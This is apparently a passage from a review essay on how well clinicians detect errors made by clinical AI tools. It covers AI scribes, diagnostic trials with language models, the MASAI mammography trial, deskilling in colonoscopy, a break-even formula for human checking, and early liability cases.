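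Omissions are especially hard to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians with the source document next to the summary caught 50.4% of omissions, and treats this as an optimistic upper limit. In another study it cites, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports. That task was easier, because a sentence with a missing word often reads oddly. A doctor checking a scribe's note after a full clinic may have only memory to compare it with.

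The experiments provide the least evidence about clinicians who spot an error but don't act on it. A doctor in a clinic who disagrees with the software faces the paperwork and legal risk that Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe, while a radiologist working through a test set faces neither. The Shared CAIRE interviews include a doctor who felt pressure to follow a recommendation, but they don't measure how often clinicians give in to such pressure. Laboratory studies probably overstate how often clinicians act on the errors they spot.

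Asking people why they changed their minds is one way to separate the causes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked this of radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A doctor can therefore become more confident because the AI agrees, without looking at the image again, which is a problem if both are wrong.

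### Errors in notes and messages

Studies of AI tools in daily use show what clinicians do with drafts but reveal very little about the errors they miss. The most detailed figures come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, which Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit.

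Omissions appeared in 18% of the assessed drafts and invented statements in 11.5%. The doctors judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Others gave the wrong dose of a drug or left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. The true rate could be higher, because errors the doctors didn't notice weren't counted.

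In the scribe vendor's editing data for 960 notes, doctors typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) connects the unedited notes with the temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. This may be too pessimistic, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problem to correct. If the unedited notes were typical and doctors signed them all without reading them, about eight would have contained a potentially serious error, though there may have been none if doctors read them carefully.

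The differences between doctors are more informative. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the AI's words, and another changed 69.3%. Style and specialty must explain some of that gap, but it is hard to believe that all the doctors checked with the same care. Taylor and colleagues sensibly suggest that hospitals monitor both heavily edited and unedited notes for early signs that doctors' vigilance is changing.

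To measure detection, researchers would have to find the errors in the drafts independently and see which ones remain in the signed notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that few studies have compared real drafts with the final versions. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that the published evidence on AI scribes doesn't show whether reviewers are competent to review the drafts, or whether they review them at all. They also argue that no study has measured whether the notes trainees sign are accurate.

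Results from speech recognition, an older technology, are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. People can evidently correct most mistakes under the right conditions. But speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model is more likely to produce a sensible sentence that is false.

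Override rates alone are weak evidence of how well clinicians catch AI errors, because clinicians may leave a draft unused if it is wrong, badly worded or simply unnecessary. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York for about ten months and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's draft replies to patients' messages. The rate was low partly because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

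### Why better software may be harder to check

Most of the experiments included far more errors than clinicians would see in practice. Three in ten of the main mammogram suggestions were wrong, as were half of the ChatGPT answers in the altered group. Mistakes also couldn't harm any patients. Doctors may take more care with real patients, so the experiments could overstate how often they miss errors. But the experiments could also understate it, because doctors may be more suspicious of a tool that keeps making mistakes than of one that rarely does. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but they don't reliably show how many errors reach patients.

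Rarer errors would probably be harder to catch. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is too unreliable for health services to depend on it so heavily for safe AI, and that tools should be designed to support it. AHRQ, the US government agency for healthcare quality research, calls the mechanism "automation complacency". People monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones, because a long run of correct outputs gives them no reason to look hard at the next one. Bainbridge had described much the same problem in process plants.

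At the error rate found at UC Davis, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would encounter about one potentially serious error daily. If the software became ten times more reliable, the doctor would encounter one about every two weeks, after reading nearly 190 harmless notes. Few people would read the next note as carefully as the first.

The errors that remain are also likely to be more plausible. Developers can most easily find and remove nonsense such as the stomach drug that became "plant care". They may miss a dose that would suit most patients but is wrong for a particular one, even after several rounds of improvement, because it looks right to the people testing the software too.

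The clinician also has less time for each case. Hospitals buy these tools partly to save work, and AHRQ notes that clinicians may have to review less carefully to get that benefit. *For the record* cites simulations in which editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes. At that pace, 20 notes would take an hour and a half. A manager who sees that the drafts are nearly always right may reasonably ask why the doctor needs so long, and book more patients.

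A lower detection rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose 53 of every 1,000 notes contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of these errors, so about 11 get through. If better software leaves only 5 errors and doctors catch 40%, 3 get through, so patients are safer even though the doctors are worse at checking. But checking now prevents 2 errors instead of 42, and it may take nearly as much of the doctors' time. It is also least effective when it is most needed, such as when an update suddenly makes a trusted tool unreliable.

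How fast clinicians' vigilance declines with AI is still a guess, because none of these experiments both varied the share of wrong answers and followed the same clinicians for months. The prediction of a decline rests mainly on research into other kinds of automation, though that research is extensive and there is no obvious reason doctors would be exempt.

### Losing the skill to check

Experience was the clearest protection in the image-reading experiments, so it would be worrying if using AI eroded it. The best evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the video during the examination and hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds something. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that, once AI had become routine, experienced Polish endoscopists working without it found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, than before it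 was introduced. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced endoscopists | 6 experienced and 7 less experienced endoscopists |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third with AI |
| Comparison | The three months before and after AI became routine | Before, during and after a period of using AI |
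| Measure | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma | Share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Result without AI | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Polish fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who went without AI over the same months. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, for instance if doctors kept the AI for the patients they were most concerned about. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss would last, and it's unclear from the data whether the doctors had lost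 a skill or had just become less attentive when the software was off.

The doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients when they examined others without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that withdraws its software for good, but not for one where the software fails unexpectedly or misses a polyp while it is running.

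The Norwegian result is also compatible with some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which allows for a modest decline. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss, and one of them performed only 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable concern but not yet an established effect. They also provide no direct evidence about trainees who use AI from the start and may never acquire the skill.

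### What has helped

Warnings about individual answers have the best experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second randomised trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors saw only the advice. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. They then saw a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three language models.

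The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This useful gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier ChatGPT trial, although the two trials used different models and the figures aren't strictly comparable. The design can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. I expect the lights matter more, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three answers to distrust.

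The lights also depend on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that second readers in general improve safety only if they don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Planting errors in one model's answers is a favourable test, because nothing would lead the other models to make the same errors. If all the models had learned the same mistake from similar data, the light would be green.

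Explanations have mixed results. The heat maps in the *JAMA* study made no clear difference, but written reasoning can help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats, and *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises the outcome. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image and may notice where it goes wrong, whereas a list mainly adds plausible answers to choose from.

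Making clinicians think harder is a less dependable safeguard than it sounds. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which "cognitive forcing", or prompting people to question their first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. That trial did not involve AI, so it doesn't rule out designs in which doctors commit to an answer before seeing the software's. Raka and colleagues propose a promising but untested exercise in which trainees look for errors planted in notes, then compare how many they thought they had caught with how many they actually caught.

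Hospitals could use planted errors to measure how well clinicians detect mistakes, as well as to train them, as long as the test cases never reach a patient's record. Airport security already inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice. Angioni and Di Bello (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence as a cognitive intervention*, propose a gentler method for routine care. In a random sample of cases, the software would briefly hold back its output and ask for the doctor's own leading diagnosis, and the hospital could then see how often the output changed that diagnosis. They also propose that hospitals review high-risk recommendations that doctors accepted, because an audit of overrides alone can only find errors that someone has already caught.

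## Does a clinician's check make the result better than AI alone?

Emanuel and colleagues argue that a clinician can correct some of an AI tool's errors and still end up with a worse result than the tool would have produced alone. Whether that happens depends partly on how often the tool is wrong.

### Errors removed and errors added

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. An error that the clinician detects but doesn't correct, such as a wrong dose that a doctor replaces with another wrong dose, doesn't count toward *d*.

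After the check, the errors that remain are the ones the clinician failed to correct, *e*(1 − *d*), plus the ones the clinician introduced, (1 − *e*)*o*. The final error rate is therefore:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The check helps only if this is lower than *e*, which happens when *e* is greater than *o*/(*d* + *o*).

Suppose clinicians correct 40% of the AI's errors and spoil 3% of its correct outputs. The break-even point is 0.03/0.43, or about 7%. This is what happens to 1,000 cases at different error rates:

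| AI's error rate | Errors by the AI | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 60 | 26 | 116 (11.6%) |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 (7.0%) |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 (5.9%) |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 (3.6%) |

The same clinician, working equally well, improves a mediocre tool and makes a good one worse.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't. At a 5% error rate, the check adds about 1.4 errors for each one it removes. The check would still reduce total harm if the errors it removed were, on average, more than 1.4 times as serious as those it added.

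It also holds *d* and *o* fixed, although both depend on the tool and the setting. As software improves, its remaining errors are probably harder to recognise, so *d* should fall. But doctors who trust the software more will also overrule it less often, so *o* should fall too. If both halve, the break-even point stays at about 7%, and the check makes less difference in either direction. Whether the break-even point rises or falls depends on which of them falls faster, and nobody can work that out from the AI's accuracy.

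Clinicians can also check only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors in the 5% example fall among 200 cases that the software marks as uncertain. If clinicians check only those 200, they correct 16 errors and add about 5, which leaves 39, compared with 50 for the AI alone and 59 when clinicians check everything. This only works if the cases marked as uncertain really are the ones where the software tends to make errors.

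### Better than the doctor, or better than the AI?

Most studies compare clinicians' performance with and without AI. That comparison is useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it is a poor test of the human check. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve by always following its advice, without contributing anything. A study can show that the check makes care more accurate only if the clinician and the AI together outperform the AI alone.

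People in medical informatics long assumed that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this the field's "fundamental theorem" and argues that recent results contradict it.

Some AI tools work only alongside a clinician, so they have no "AI alone" result to compare with. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks possible polyps raised the share of colonoscopies where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, but someone still has to steer the endoscope. The comparison matters most for tasks the software could complete by itself, such as reading a scan or proposing a diagnosis from a written record.

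Even for those tasks, many studies don't report how the AI performs alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 121 of which reported positive results. But those results included user acceptance and time saved as well as accuracy, and many studies had no group working without AI. Among the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The 121 positive results are therefore good evidence that studies of clinical AI usually find some benefit, but weak evidence about whether a clinician's check improves on AI alone.

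In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 studies in clinical settings. They concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve full complementarity, meaning a better result than either achieves alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case before seeing the output.

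That last finding complicates the advice to have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Doctors who commit first accept less of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, so the design raises both *d* and *o*. With an accurate tool, the cases where this can make the result worse are far more common than the cases where it can help.

There is still little pooled evidence on language models in particular. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Feuerriegel and colleagues combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found that assistance improved diagnosis by 0.20 standard deviations. This gain is small but fairly secure, and means that the average assisted doctor would outscore about 58% of unassisted ones. The result doesn't show how assisted doctors compare with the AI alone.

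*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies published up to June 2025, but could pool only two or three for any one outcome. Scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.9 percentage points with AI, but the expected range for a new study's result was from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In the studies with three arms, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. Documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36% even with a clinician involved.

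### Newer trials of doctors with language models

In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The obvious explanation at the time was that the doctors knew little about using a chatbot, and later researchers tried to get better results.

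*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of cases, but with a version of GPT-4 built to compare its own reasoning with the doctor's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that cited its sources. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), later extended with a randomised trial, used the much newer GPT-5.4.

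| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, adapted GPT-4 | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout with citations | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Lowest | Higher | Many systems higher still |

AI helped the doctors in all three later trials, but the doctors with AI did not outscore the AI alone in any of them. The gap in the Everett trial is small enough to be due to chance.

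The Chanda trial is the most useful for the formula because the researchers report enough counts to calculate *d* and *o*. Each of 46 doctors from 21 countries, all of whom treat skin disease, answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the doctors first gave their own answer. They then saw the AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer.

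The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so *d* was 34%. The AI was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up wrong in 67 of them, so *o* was 10%. Overall, the AI alone was wrong 12.5% of the time, and the doctors' final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time. At these values of *d* and *o*, the doctors' final answers would have been more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

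In 61 of those 67 decisions, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and did not accept the AI's right one. In the other six, the doctor had started with the right answer and abandoned it.

In all 31 successes, the doctor had been right from the start and did not change the answer. In the 44 cases where the doctor and the AI were both wrong at first, no doctor went on to find the right answer. This kind of check adds the doctor's existing knowledge to the AI's but does not seem to produce new thinking.

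Doctors accepted the AI's answer more often when they thought a citation supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Doctors who started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's right one 77% of the time with such a citation and 34% of the time without one. When the AI was wrong and the doctor started with the right answer, the doctor kept it in 8 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation and in 23 of 25 without one. These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. Still, the results suggest that citations, which hospitals might buy as a safeguard, can make doctors better at accepting good advice and worse at resisting bad advice. Whether that is a net gain depends on how often the AI is wrong.

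Llama-4 Scout is also not a strong model by current standards. Chanda and colleagues chose it because a clinic could run it on its own computers. GPT-5 with the same retrieval system answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. If doctors had treated its answers as they treated Llama's, their check would have raised the error rate from 7% to about 14%. Doctors might well defer more to a better model, but in this trial nobody told them how good the model was.

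Wu and colleagues set a harder and more realistic task. They based 100 cases on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In April 2026, 101 American generalists each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

Doctors wrote better plans with access to AI, but many AI systems still scored higher on their own than doctors using AI. Transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out. If the doctors had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's responses in those conversations. The doctors evidently knew useful things that the model had missed, but they lost this advantage by ignoring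 much of what it suggested.

This result is weaker evidence against the human check than it first appears, because the doctors were writing their own plans with a chatbot available, and those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. A doctor who started from a complete AI draft and deleted the errors would probably omit far less. The scoring may also have favoured the software, because it counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it, and doctors may not write down advice they would routinely give any patient. Language models also drafted the list of possible actions, although doctors reviewed it and specialists did the rating.

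### When two opinions are better than one

One exception to the general pattern is a randomised trial of medical students diagnosing rheumatic diseases, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*. Students with a language model were more accurate than either students without it or the model alone, which researchers have rarely demonstrated, according to the paper. The result is odd given the trials of qualified doctors, who know more and might be expected to contribute more. Perhaps the students were more willing to change their minds.

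The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which the most reliable diagnoses came from combining the answers of several people and several AI systems. People and AI made systematically different errors, so one could often make up for the other's mistakes. This is good evidence that clinicians have something to add. But the study combined diagnoses, whereas in an ordinary check one person decides which answer to use.

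Clinicians often misjudge how much weight to give an AI's output. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

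The two answers also have to be independent, but one can easily influence the other. In one arm of the Everett trial, the doctor gave an opinion first, and the AI was supposed to analyse the case separately before comparing the two. In a sample of those cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The doctor's answer seems to have influenced the AI's, so the agreement between them was less informative than it looked.

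Hospitals could get a second opinion from another AI instead of a person. Wu and colleagues also tested this and found that it could reduce potential harm, especially when the models came from different companies. But some combinations did worse than the best model alone, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review, since a weak reviewer, whether a person or an AI, adds errors.

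### The Swedish mammography trial

All of these experiments used written cases or stored images. MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, tested a complete workflow on women attending screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

Lund University explains that in the AI arm, only mammograms with high risk scores went to two radiologists, and the software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% fall in workload that the trial measured.

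*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) presents the trial's full results. It reports on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises.

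| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Some reports have overstated the result for interval cancers. ecancer, for example, says that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate in the other arm, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a large fall or a modest rise. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they narrowly did, since the upper limit of the interval was 18% higher.

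Screening in the AI arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but that arm had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some of them may never have caused illness. Such overdiagnosed cancers would also make sensitivity look better, because they count as cancers found by screening. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

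Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a score on written cases. The radiologists had ordinary workloads, as few of the women had cancer as in normal screening, and a missed tumour could harm someone. Data from routine practice also support the result. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women may explain part of the gain.

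But MASAI does not show how much the radiologist's check added to AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both arms. The trial compared AI plus one or two readers with two readers and no AI, so it is good evidence that software can replace the second radiologist for most women.

Other studies suggest that the remaining radiologist improves the result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of AI reading alone and estimated a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 92.4%. At that specificity, the software would wrongly flag 76 of every 1,000 women without cancer. MASAI's radiologists, working with AI, wrongly recalled about 15. These studies used different software, women and thresholds, and a programme could set the software to flag fewer women, but it would then miss more cancers.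 Still, the large difference suggests that much of a human reader's value in screening comes from dismissing false alarms.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing AI alone. It found that AI reading alone was non-inferior to reading by two radiologists, according to the review by Ciurescu and colleagues. However, the mammograms that the software flagged went to a consensus meeting of radiologists before any woman was recalled. The study therefore supports dropping the human check on mammograms the software doesn't flag and keeping it on those it does. This makes sense because the software is wrong about flagged mammograms far more often than about unflagged ones.

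### Better notes, similar outcomes

A trial in Kenya shows why good scores may not lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The software read their notes during the consultation and warned them when something looked wrong. They could take or ignore its advice.

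Expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of officers who had the software. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those officers' patients and 2.0% of other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the AI, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also compatible with no effect. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

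Many primary care patients recover whatever plan the clinician writes, and others do badly because they can't afford the medicine or don't return for follow-up. A better plan makes no difference to either group. Tests on written cases count every improvement in the plan as a success, so they are likely to exaggerate how much patients gain from AI. For the same reason, they may exaggerate how much patients lose when a clinician wrongly changes a correct AI answer.

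The Kenyan researchers also examined 1,000 of the software's most serious warnings. An expert panel judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was clinically justified in only 28% of cases.

Clinicians in a real clinic appear to have rejected a lot of good advice, as the doctors did in the experiments. But the reviewers worked from records, and a clinician may have had reasons that weren't in the notes, such as a test the clinic couldn't perform. The software was also checking the clinician, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. And the trial had no group in which the AI's advice took effect automatically, so it can't show whether patients would have done better that way.

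Studies that use written cases have the opposite weakness. They can compare all three arrangements, but they give the doctor and the AI exactly the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is retaining fluid or hear about recent vomiting, so leaving out the patient removes much of the doctor's advantage. The trials of doctors with language models therefore show that doctors add little when they have no more information than the AI, and probably understate how much they add when they do.

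To measure whether the clinician's check improves results in real care, researchers would need to record three things for each patient: what the AI recommended before the clinician saw it, what the clinician decided, and which of them turned out to be right. Hospitals could collect the first two automatically. The third is harder, because nobody sees what would have happened under the decision that wasn't followed. For low-risk cases, researchers could randomly assign some patients to receive the AI's decision without review. A screening trial could do this with mammograms that the software scores as low-risk, but it would have to be very large. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer in MASAI, and the trial needed more than 50,000 women in each arm to rule out a 20% increase in that rate.

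## Who is held liable in practice?

Critics of relying on clinicians to check AI predict that courts will hold clinicians liable when they miss an AI error that harms a patient. Court decisions are the best test of that prediction, but there are very few. Pending lawsuits show whom patients sue, but not who will win. Experiments with mock jurors show how ordinary people judge a doctor in a hypothetical case. Surveys and interviews show only what clinicians expect, which is weak evidence of how courts behave but can still affect how patients are treated.

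### What courts have decided

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 had nothing to do with healthcare, and few concerned AI. The medical cases fall into three groups:

- A fault in software that manages care or resources harms a patient, who sues the developer, the hospital or both. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led doctors to think they had scheduled a medicine when they had not.
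- A clinician consults software before making a decision. The patient sues the developer for a bad design, the clinician for relying on it, or both.
- Software inside a device, such as a surgical robot or an infusion pump, malfunctions or is set up wrongly. After a mistake in reprogramming one pump led to a fatal dose of morphine, the defendants were physicians, a technician and a clinic.

The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) comes closest to what the critics fear. Joshua Sampson was a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects. A heart-screening program classified him as normal, physicians followed its output, and he died weeks later. His widow sued the developer, two other companies and two doctors. The lower court ruled for the defendants without a trial, and she appealed.

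According to Mello and Guha, the case could go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinised the output or reached the right answer themselves. The court decided only that a jury could consider whether they were negligent. The ordinary negligence claim against the developer failed, partly because the developer's licence agreement gave physicians the final decision and partly because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. The developer therefore benefited from a contract that made physicians responsible for the decision, which is much what Lawton and colleagues warn about.

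One state's ruling is not a general rule, and other courts have let negligence claims against software developers proceed. Another court dismissed a non-medical claim partly because it did not consider an algorithm a product. Courts also seem to treat AI like ordinary software, so an old case about a simple program could influence a new one about a language model.

Mello and Guha note that patients struggle to sustain a claim about software unless they can identify a specific design defect, which protects developers and makes the doctor a more attractive target. But they also note that AI performs differently for different groups of patients, so it is hard to prove that a doctor should have known the output was unreliable for a particular person. It is therefore especially hard to win a claim against a clinician over the hidden faults that worry critics most.

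None of this settles how using AI changes the standard of care. A chapter in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) found no case that had directly addressed the question. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports that experts still see few established precedents.

### Whom patients are suing now

Two of the best-documented American lawsuits concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021. A third lawsuit concerns a chatbot that a patient used without a clinician.

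| Plaintiff | Defendants | Allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin Ralph | Acclarent and others, in a Texas state court | TruDi misled her surgeon in June 2022, contributing to an artery injury and a stroke | Unproven; the makers deny that the AI caused the injury |
| Donna Fernihough | Acclarent and others, in a federal court in Texas | Flaws in TruDi's guidance contributed to a ruptured artery and a stroke in May 2023 | Unproven; the makers deny it |
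| Scott Winters | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in the lungs | Filed in July 2026 |

Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, according to Reuters' special report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Fernihough claims that Acclarent knew the AI could give inconsistent and inaccurate results, according to MedBound Times' *AI Enters Operating Rooms, Raising Alarms Over Surgical Errors and Patient Safety*. Both women's cases focus on the maker, contrary to the prediction that patients will pursue the clinician first. But TruDi is a physical device with built-in software, so it fits product liability much better than a recommendation in an electronic record does.

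Reports to the FDA give the plaintiffs a little support. According to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), the agency received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to the system, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The counts do not show how many operations used the system in each period or whether the AI caused any of the problems.

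When there is no clinician to sue, a patient can sue the developer directly, as Winters did in the case reported in The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). OpenAI cannot argue that a doctor should have caught the error, although it might argue that the patient should have.

### Why there are so few cases

Lawsuits over a medical technology usually begin years after its introduction. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites data from Cook County, Illinois, showing that the first lawsuit came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI. Even if the gap were as short as MRI's, the first lawsuit over a language-model tool that hospitals adopted in 2024 would not come until about 2028.

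Before a case begins, the patient has to be injured, discover the injury, learn that AI was involved and find a lawyer. The case then takes years. The docket number in *Sampson* dates from 2017, but the Alabama court didn't rule until 2023, and that ruling only allowed the case to go to trial.

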